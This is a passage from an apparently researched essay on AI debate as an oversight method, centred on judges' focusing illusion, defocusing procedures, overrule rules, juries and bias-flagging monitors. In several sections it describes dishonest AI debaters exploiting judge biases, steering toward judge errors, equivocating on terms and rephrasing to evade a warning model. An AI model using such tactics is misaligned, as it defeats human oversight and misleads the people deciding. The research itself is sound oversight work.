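The evidence for interference isn't conclusive. In the third experiment, average disappointment fell from 4.10 with no task to 2.14 after the diary. That is well below the midpoint of 3, and a pull towards the middle of the scale can't move an average past the midpoint. Also, Sevdalis and Harvey studied memories of regret, whereas Wilson and colleagues studied predictions. In Wilson and colleagues' first study, the diary changed predictions for the days after the game but not for the day itself, which fits their account better than general interference. But their diaries moderated predictions about the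 space accident and the war by similar amounts on every day.

Walsh's own experiments had mixed results. In the first, people predicted their happiness after a year with multiple sclerosis. Some first rated how the disease would affect eight other characteristics, such as how independent, friendly or boring they were. This exercise raised the average prediction from 2.61 to 3.86 on a scale from 1 (much less happy) to 9 (much more happy), with 5 meaning no change. On a scale from 1 (not happy) to 9 (very happy), it raised the average from 3.51 to 4.19, but that increase could be due to chance.

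Walsh suggests that the first scale helped because it made people notice how much about them would stay the same. But the average moved about halfway towards 5 on both scales, as we would expect from interference. However, in a later experiment, an exercise based on activities did not moderate predictions, even on the scale that asked about change. If any extra task were enough to moderate predictions, that exercise should have worked too.

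### Thinking about adaptation

Even a successful defocusing exercise may leave a judge underestimating how well the families will get used to the cold. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) compared defocusing with exercises that draw attention to emotional adaptation. Hikmiah and Rahajeng took their three exercises from this paper and report that the original result was not significant. According to Walsh, asking people to predict how their experience of a condition would change over time did make their predictions less extreme. Ubel and colleagues concluded that failing to foresee adaptation explains these errors better than the focusing illusion does.

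Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested whether thinking about adaptation changes how people value health states. The 359 participants made person trade-offs, judging how many people with one condition would have to be helped to do as much good as helping a given number with another. Walsh reports that people valued life with paraplegia more highly after thinking about their own ability to adapt to difficult situations.

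These results are a reason to ask a debate judge what the third winter inland would be like, in addition to what else happens in winter. But a higher rating is more accurate only if people adapt to the condition as well as the judge now expects.

### Judging each town separately and fixing the weights

Judges could first rate each town without comparing it with the other, because people who see two options side by side can exaggerate differences of degree. This would bring the judges closer to the position of the families, since comparing takes effort and people absorbed in what they are doing rarely stop to imagine the alternative.

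Judges may find it hard to keep the other town out of mind, though, since the students in the California experiment seem to have made a comparison without being asked. Two judges who each saw only one town would avoid a direct comparison, but they might use the rating scale differently. Separate ratings can also understate real differences in degree. A judge who sees only one town may rate a three-week wait for a doctor as normal, without learning that the wait in the other town is three days.

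Before hearing any arguments, the judge could also decide how much each aspect of life should count. The coastal debater could then describe February vividly without increasing the weight on climate. The judge would have to apply these weights when reaching the verdict, because people can rank their priorities sensibly and then ignore the ranking, as the California students did.

The weights also have to refer to the actual difference between the towns. "How important is climate?" is too vague, because the answer depends on whether the judge is imagining a slightly colder winter or an Arctic one. A better question is whether the families would gain more by swapping the inland climate for the coastal one or the coastal job market for the inland one.

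Even this protects the judge only from distortions that the debate introduces. A judge who already overrates climate will give it too large a weight. Fixed weights also wouldn't correct false beliefs about the towns. The students in the California experiment expected California to be better in most of the respects listed in the earlier table, so a sensibly weighted total of their beliefs would probably still have favoured it.

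Fixed weights would also prevent the judge from learning from a good argument, such as one about many of the children having severe asthma. Instead, the judge could change a weight only after explaining in writing how the new information affects the families' lives. No published experiment appears to have tested fixed weights, or separate ratings followed by a comparison, on debate judges.

### Asking people who already live there

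The judge could rely less on imagination and more on what people who live in the two towns report. Walsh describes a study by Gilbert and colleagues in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man than when they saw his photograph and profile. They had expected the profile to be more useful.

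Walsh found that telling people how happy those with an illness are also reduced the bias in their predictions, but that it helped less when they were given a description of the illness too. This is a problem for debate, because judges will nearly always hear descriptions of the options. A survey showing that inland residents are content may therefore have less influence once the coastal debater has described the snow. Walsh also made predictions less extreme by having people consider the whole range of well-being among those with an illness. This suggests that people may start from an extreme case, so the judge should see the spread of residents' answers as well as the average.

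People who live with a condition have their own biases, but these don't always lead them to overstate their happiness. The dialysis patients studied by Riis and colleagues, for instance, estimated quite accurately how much time they spent in different moods.

Comparisons with the past are less trustworthy. Walsh cites work by Dolan and Kahneman suggesting that patients misremember how they felt before their illness. A survey should therefore ask residents how they feel now, not how much happier they have become since moving. It should also ask the same questions in the same way in both towns, because *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) found that people's ratings of health conditions depend on the perspective they take and the context of the task.

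A more detailed approach is the day reconstruction method, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode and report what they did and how they felt. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider this method as a possible alternative to evaluating policies by people's stated preferences, which may reflect the focusing illusion and people's failure to foresee that they will adapt.

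Such data can show how much one difference should count. If it affects h of a person's H waking hours and changes how those hours feel by u points on average, its effect on the day's average mood is

hu / H.

Suppose the inland winter makes one hour of a 16-hour day two points less pleasant. That lowers the day's average by 2/16, or about 0.13 points. A half-point change during six hours of work has a larger effect, about 0.19 points, because work fills more of the day.

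If the figures describe the feelings of people who have lived in the towns for years, they already include any adaptation. But they can't show how new families would feel in their first winter, and they apply only if the government has chosen mood as its measure of well-being.

### Correcting too much

A defocusing prompt tends to make any circumstance look less important, including one that causes lasting harm. Suppose a judge first guesses that the inland winter and the shortage of work on the coast would each lower a family's well-being by 10 points. In the long run, the winter would actually lower it by 2 points and the shortage of work by 7, so the inland town is better.

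If a general reminder about adaptation makes the judge halve both guesses, each becomes 5. The judge still has no reason to prefer the inland town and now underestimates the harm from unemployment. The coastal debater can gain an advantage by applying the reminder only to unemployment. The debater truthfully says that people without work still see their friends, play with their children and watch television, and that outsiders overestimate how much one misfortune affects a life. The judge then estimates the harm at 10 inland and 5 on the coast, and chooses the wrong town.

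The main danger of letting debaters invoke the focusing illusion is that the argument can be used against the other side's best point while sounding like a correction of the judge's error. The inland debater could refute it with evidence that unemployment has lasting effects, but would have to persuade a judge who has just learned not to trust strong reactions to hardship.

How much to discount a harm depends on what it is. Oswald and Powdthavee (2005), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, followed people who became disabled and found that their mental well-being recovered markedly, but that they adapted only partially to severe disability. Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than other people do, but with pain this gap can reverse. *A REVERSAL IN THE PUBLIC/PATIENT DISCREPANCY* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) reports that pain patients rated life with pain lower than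 people without it did. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate conditions that have no clear outward sign. Prompting a judge to think about everything else in life would probably make this error worse.

The judge also cannot assume that the more upsetting harm will last longer. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes the "region-beta paradox", the tendency of intense feelings to fade more quickly than mild ones. A damp flat may therefore bother a family for longer than the shock of moving does.

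Some judges may also have no focusing illusion to correct. Walsh cites research by Lam and colleagues in which people from collectivist cultures did not show the effect, perhaps because they were already thinking about more than the event in question. A prompt that led such judges to discount a harm could make an accurate judgment worse.

### A procedure for the judge

The judge's instructions could combine a diary with the calculation based on hours. The diary would remind the judge of the rest of the day, and the calculation would keep the judge from simply discounting whatever sounded most vivid. The instructions for the two towns might read as follows.

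1. Before reading any arguments, write down how a family would probably spend an ordinary weekday three years after moving to each town. Use surveys of how residents spend their time if they exist.
2. Read the debate and list the differences between the towns that the debaters have established.
3. For each difference, estimate how many hours a day it affects, averaged over the year, and how many points better or worse those hours would feel.
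4. Check for evidence of how people feel after living with that difference for several years, and adjust the estimate up or down if necessary. Do not apply a general discount for adaptation.
5. Multiply the hours by the points and add up the results for each town.
6. Consider anything serious that an ordinary day leaves out, such as a medical emergency. If the final verdict differs from the total, explain why in writing.

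With fictitious figures, the result of the fifth step might look like this.

| Difference | Better town | Hours a day | Points | Hours × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder winter | Coast | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More work | Inland | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shorter commute | Inland | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The inland town leads by 3.5 to 2, and its shorter waits for a doctor count further in its favour at the last step. The coastal debater can still argue that the cold affects more than an hour a day, but has to say which hours. Because the judge wrote the diary before the debate, the debater will find it harder to exaggerate how much of the day the cold affects.

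The third step is the weakest, because a judge who imagines an hour in the cold will probably concentrate on the cold. If the judge put the cold's effect at 4 points instead of 2, the coast would win by 4 to 3.5. Residents' reports of how they feel outdoors in winter would help most. An LLM judge could follow the same steps, but the defocusing experiments all used people. No published study appears to have tested a procedure like this on human or LLM judges.

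## Changes to the debate protocol

A judge with a focusing illusion may see no need for a diary or a calculation. Some researchers have therefore proposed changing the rules of debate so that the right side can win even if judges keep their biases.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a rule for judges who make systematic errors that nobody can locate in advance. In their version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show it is false. They also ask the judge smaller questions, and Hilton and Irving assume the judge gets at most a fraction ε of these wrong. If ε is 0.02, for example, the judge is wrong on at most one question in fifty.

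Bob then gets a limited power to overrule the judge.

1. Bob chooses a test R that marks some questions and leaves the rest alone.
2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in a reference distribution μ. In symbols, Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for questions x from μ.
3. When the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
4. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

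If both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives whatever Bob marks. Bob could mark and correct precisely the questions the judge gets wrong, so a false statement should lose as long as the assumption about ε holds.

Suppose Alice argues that the coastal town is better, and her case depends on one question, whether the milder winter would do more for the families than the extra jobs inland. The judge says yes, but Bob marks the question, changes the answer to no, and wins. Alice would do better with three separate lines of evidence, each strong enough to prove her case on its own, because Bob would have to overrule the judge on all three.

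But Bob can also overrule correct answers. If Alice argues that the inland town is better and her case depends on the same question, Bob can reverse the judge's answer again. Then neither statement can win. An inconclusive debate is better than a wrong verdict, but the government still has to decide where to send the families.

A commenter on the proposal gave a more extreme example, in which the judge can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alice wants to establish this for one program. The answers relevant to her program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overrule all of them. The same problem affects any true statement that depends on a few specialised questions.

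Bob's test also has to cover every question that might come up, which makes it far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving would replace the written test with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question, someone would ask Cliff whether to overrule the judge on it, then reset Cliff so that the next answer can't depend on the last. Hilton and Irving would also check on a sample of questions from μ that Cliff doesn't overrule the judge too often. The idea comes from the cross-examination rule in earlier debates. Its drawback is that Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and they aren't sure how to avoid this.

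Someone also has to choose ε, and the discussion of the proposal includes two suggestions for how. One is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and see how often the judge disagrees with them. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, which bases ε on what is workable rather than what is safe. With the first method, the experts might share the judge's focusing illusion on welfare questions, and their agreement with the judge would then make ε look smaller than it is.

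The error rate may not be small. In the study of working women's moods by Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, the average predictions exaggerated the gap in all four contrasts but got its direction wrong in only one. The error rate is therefore one in four for questions about which group spends more time in a bad mood, and four in four for questions about how much more. Letting Bob overrule even a quarter of the judge's answers would practically hand him the judge's role.

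### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The choice of μ causes a deeper problem. μ could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally answer, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Hilton and Irving warn that the two may be very different. Debaters may learn to ask strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and people who are reliable on ordinary questions may get most of these wrong.

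Even ordinary welfare questions can let a debater exploit a judge's focusing illusion. Suppose a judge gets 20 of every 1,000 such questions wrong, and all 20 compare a vivid difference with a dull one, such as snow with waiting times. A debater learns during training that these comparisons win. After training, they make up half of the questions that reach the judge.

If ε is 2 percent of the induced distribution, the judge gets 50 of every 100 questions wrong and Bob can correct only two of them. If ε is 2 percent of the natural distribution, Bob can mark all comparisons between vivid and dull differences, because they are rare in ordinary life. He can correct all of the judge's mistakes, but he can also defeat any true statement that depends on such a comparison. So the rule either fails to protect the judge or prevents the debate from settling the questions it was meant to settle.

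Researchers can observe the induced distribution of questions by recording what trained debaters ask. To measure how often judges get those questions wrong, they would also need the right answers, which they rarely have for questions about welfare.

### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it works. The argument is that debate makes the agent honest in all but a small fraction of cases, and that so few errors can't do serious damage in this setting.

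The argument assumes, first, that the bias in human judgments is limited and, second, that the AI model standing in for human judges does not depart too far from what people would say. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they are concerned only with systematic ones, such as those that arise when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. A model that imitated people perfectly would meet the second assumption and still have people's focusing illusion.

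To support the first assumption, Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields like mathematics. Where answers are not known, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. Buhl and colleagues admit that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that judges may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

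They also limit the case to technical questions about AI and exclude value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased on technical questions. The choice between the two towns is therefore outside its scope. The choice would also fail the requirement that a small number of decisions cannot do much harm, because a single decision moves several hundred families, and retraining the system afterwards would do little to help them.

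Even within its scope, the case does not rule out something like the argument from the weather. Buhl and colleagues note that a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or an unhelpful framing. They hope that also debating the agent's individual steps will reduce this risk.

The safety case uses prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob assigns a probability to each. The debate returns no answer if small changes in the probabilities would change the outcome. In the earlier example where the inland town leads by only 0.18 to 0.15, the judge would probably get no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

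Alice could also use a term in different senses in different claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that judges who see only single claims may not notice, and that prover-estimator debate does not penalise this. In a welfare debate, Alice could show that higher incomes make people "better off", using life satisfaction, and that sunshine makes them "better off", using mood on sunny days. Each claim might be true even if the town with both advantages scored higher on neither measure.

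One suggestion is to let debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. The inland debater could then stop the judge from comparing snow with job vacancies, but so could a coastal debater who expected to lose that comparison.

### Why a jury might help

In recursive debate, which includes prover-estimator debate, the debaters repeatedly split a question into smaller ones, and the judge answers only a small question at the end. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for ways to stop debaters from exploiting this. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

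A simple calculation shows how much a jury could help. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, and the judge has a 1 percent chance of being wrong about each. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A dishonest opponent who can find that step and send it to the judge will win. If three judges who make mistakes independently decide by majority instead, at least two of them have to be wrong about the same step. The probability of that is about 0.03 percent for any given step, so across 100 steps the opponent's chance of finding such a step falls to about 3 percent.

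If all three judges make the same mistakes, however, the accuracy of a majority vote stays at 63 percent. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata recognise this problem. They predict that a majority vote will preserve an error most judges share, and that adding judges won't help. They also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, so good average accuracy is not enough. Their open questions include whether jurors should discuss the case, how to use jurors' confidence, and whether to combine people with AI judges.

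### Debates before 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas in experiments with 507 people. The debates were about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Participants then either read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, before choosing again.

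Some participants also discussed the debate in small groups. The researchers later simulated juries by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and weighting their votes either equally or in proportion to their reported confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Procedure | Before | After the debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 51.3 | 48.8 |
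| Debate, single judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

All three increases after debates are statistically significant. But single judges in the debate condition started about ten points less accurate than those in the consultancy condition, so they had more mistakes to correct. Their final lead of nine points could be due to chance, given groups of 92 and 80 people.

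The figures also imply how often people changed their minds. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 35 percent switched to the right one after a debate and 41 percent after a consultancy. Of those who started with the right answer, 11 percent abandoned it after a debate and 44 percent after a consultancy. As in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 sessions, an opponent mostly helps people who are already right to keep their answer.

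Carro and colleagues had also asked everyone a more general question first, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Among people who got this wrong, accuracy on the specific statement rose from 20 to 44 percent after a debate. This improvement was large, though not statistically significant by itself, and still left them less accurate than if they had guessed at random. In every version of the experiment, people who began with the wrong general belief were right less than half the time after the debate. A judge who already believes that a warm climate makes people much happier would be in a similar position.

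Voting did not solve this. In the 36 groups where most members had the wrong general belief, the majority was right 42 percent of the time after the debate, and the weighted vote 44 percent. Voting may also have added little overall, since 61 percent of single judges in an overlapping pool of participants were right after a debate, one to four points below the two kinds of jury.

Weighting votes by confidence helps if confident judges are more often right. They were here, where 74 percent of the judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were correct. But consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy, so a persuasive case with no opposition can also make people confident. A vivid contrast might have the same effect. If one judge is 90 percent sure of the coast after picturing the seafront, and two others are each 40 percent confident in the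 inland town, a weighted vote picks the coast by 90 to 80.

Participants' accuracy barely changed after they discussed with each other, from 63 to 62 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Kahneman's worry about jurors who already agree seems to apply here, although these groups talked for only 3 to 10 minutes.

The experiment used factual questions with known answers, and most people had no strong feelings about them. It therefore shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs about the world (the *d*'s in the earlier notation), but it didn't test whether debate or a jury can correct the weights.

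### Juries of similar AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models as judges. Without debate, the models usually answered correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 percent.

Gemma and two other small models favoured whichever argument they read first. Without any instructions about what to believe, Gemma was right in 68 percent of cases when the correct side came first and in 27 percent when it came second. Running every debate in both orders would expose this order bias, but it would not expose a focusing illusion.

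To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief and to change their minds only for strong reasons. They then formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with the true belief in a majority of one or a minority of one. The table shows the percentage of simple majority votes that were right after the debate.

| Panel | Most judges given the true belief | Most judges given the false belief |
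|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 95.5 | 12.1 |
| Seven judges | 91.9 | 20.7 |

The majority's initial belief mattered far more than the debate or the number of judges. Debates generally made Sonnet judges with true beliefs more accurate and those with false beliefs less accurate. Some of this may be because the models were obeying instructions that told them which view to take. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging alone with the same instructions, did better, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent.

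Having the Sonnet judges discuss the case until they agreed lowered overall accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Much of the fall may come from the 4 percent of panels that never agreed, which Carro and colleagues counted as wrong. But there was also pressure to conform. When three judges discussed the case without having to agree, 26 percent of those who alone held the right answer gave it up, compared with 18 percent of those who alone held the wrong one.

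Panels that mixed several models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. However, the judges in these panels also played characters with different backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed panels. Different models can share a bias, too. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant details tended to change the verdicts of several AI judges on the same prompts.

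### When most judges are wrong

A jury amplifies whatever its members tend to do. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

When p is 0.6, this is about 65 percent. When p is 0.4, it is about 35 percent, which is worse than a single judge.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
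| 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |

The judges in this table don't influence each other. They share only a tendency to overrate the same thing, such as the weather. If they also watch the same debate and hear the same description of the seafront, their votes may hardly differ, and the jury will be about as accurate as one judge. Correlated mistakes would therefore make the jury less harmful when p is 0.4 and less helpful when p is 0.6.

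A jury can raise average accuracy while doing worse than a single judge on questions with a misleading contrast. Suppose judges are right 80 percent of the time on ordinary welfare questions but 40 percent of the time on questions with a misleading contrast, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A single judge scores 60 percent. A jury of seven scores about 63 percent, because it is right 97 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 29 percent of the time on the others. A debater who has learned to use misleading contrasts will therefore win more often with a jury than with a single judge.

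Diversity helps only if some jurors don't have the illusion. If two jurors are right 40 percent of the time and a third, who has lived in both towns, is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if all three were right 40 percent of the time. The government would do better still to ask the third juror alone, but it may not know who that is. A jury of people from different countries or professions might include such a person, but a mixture of ages and occupations would not be enough if everyone thinks of snow first.

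### An agent that flags biased claims

In *Can we trust the judge*, Zaman proposes adding a third model to the debate to warn the judge. The debaters are Alice, an ordinary model, and Eve, a model trained on data from more than 130 classic psychology tasks and free to use persuasive techniques such as framing. The third model, trained on the same data as Eve, estimates how likely each claim is to exploit a human bias. If the risk is above a threshold, perhaps 0.7, the system either withholds the claim or shows it with a warning and asks the judge to reconsider. Zaman has not tested the proposal.

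Zaman would also have judges rate every claim for truth and confidence, to show where their judgment fails. A standard measure of how well they tell true claims from false ones is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of true claims they accept, the false alarm rate is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones has a d′ of about 2.6, which is very good. But a judge with a focusing illusion could achieve the same score. The coastal debater's temperatures are correct, so the judge is right to accept them, and the mistake comes afterwards. To detect it, judges would also have to rate how much each claim matters, and researchers would need some standard to compare those ratings with.

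Zaman doubts whether a model trained on psychology tasks could recognise manipulation in a long debate, and warns of both missed cases and false alarms. False alarms could outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 10 claims in 100 are misleading, and the model flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It then flags 8 misleading claims and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings are wrong.

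Withholding a claim is risky even when the model correctly identifies a vivid contrast. The coastal town has a better climate, and that deserves some weight. If the judge never hears about it, that town could lose the debate even when it is the better one. A warning lets the judge see the facts, but it may lead the judge to dismiss the weather entirely or to think about it even more. The warning would have to indicate how much weight the weather deserves, which the debate is supposed to determine.

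Judges might also defer to the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. The difference might also arise because harder questions lead to longer conversations. But a judge who trusts the model's warnings like this will repeat the model's errors. If the model also gives too much weight to sunshine, it won't warn the judge about the coastal debater's argument.

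A debater in training could also learn to avoid triggering the warnings. If the model flags emotional descriptions of the seafront, the debater may switch to a plain table of temperatures that has the same effect on the judge.

### Debating the weights

The rules could instead make the weights part of the debate. Barnes and Christiano already let debaters argue about which answer a set of true claims supports. A stricter rule would require each side to say how much each difference should count, so that the other side has a definite claim to attack. For the two towns, the debate might go as follows.

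1. The debaters list the differences between the towns and settle any disputes about the facts.
2. Each debater states how much every difference would change the families' well-being, on a measure that the government has already chosen.
3. They identify the disagreement that decides the verdict and spend the remaining rounds on it.
4. The judge rules on that disagreement, and the verdict follows by arithmetic.

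In the earlier figures, the coast leads by three points on climate and the inland town's advantages are worth 0.30 in total. Let w be the weight on climate. The coast is better only if

3w > 0.30,

so w has to be greater than 0.10. Suppose the coastal debater claims that w is 0.15 and the inland debater claims 0.05. The judge now has to decide only whether one extra point of climate raises well-being by more than 0.10.

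Debaters can bring evidence on this question. In the California experiment, students in California rated their climate 2.35 points higher than students in the Midwest rated theirs, but their satisfaction with life was only 0.01 points higher. If everything else about the two regions cancelled out, w would be about 0.004, far too low for the coast to win. The coastal debater could reply that people who hate the cold avoid the Midwest, or that some other advantage of living in the Midwest makes up for the winters. The judge would learn something about how much climate matters from these replies, but not from another description of February.

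The dispute then resembles the factual debates in which an opponent has helped judges. The coastal debater also has a harder time winning without saying anything false, because evidence can contradict a claimed weight of 0.15.

If the government has not chosen a measure of well-being before the debate, though, each debater can choose the one that suits them. The debater for a richer town would prefer life satisfaction to mood. The choice is partly a value judgment, so evidence about the towns can't settle it. The inland debater may also have to defend several weights when the coastal debater has to defend only one, and a word limit would make this harder.

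No published experiment appears to have tested a rule like this. The judge could still have a focusing illusion when deciding on w, because debating the weight of climate draws attention to climate. But people may judge importance better than they judge whole lives. The students in the California experiment ranked climate sensibly but went wrong in predicting overall satisfaction, which the judge would not have to predict under this rule. However, rating importance from 1 to 5 is much easier than choosing a weight like 0.10, and judges may have little idea what such a weight means in a family's life.
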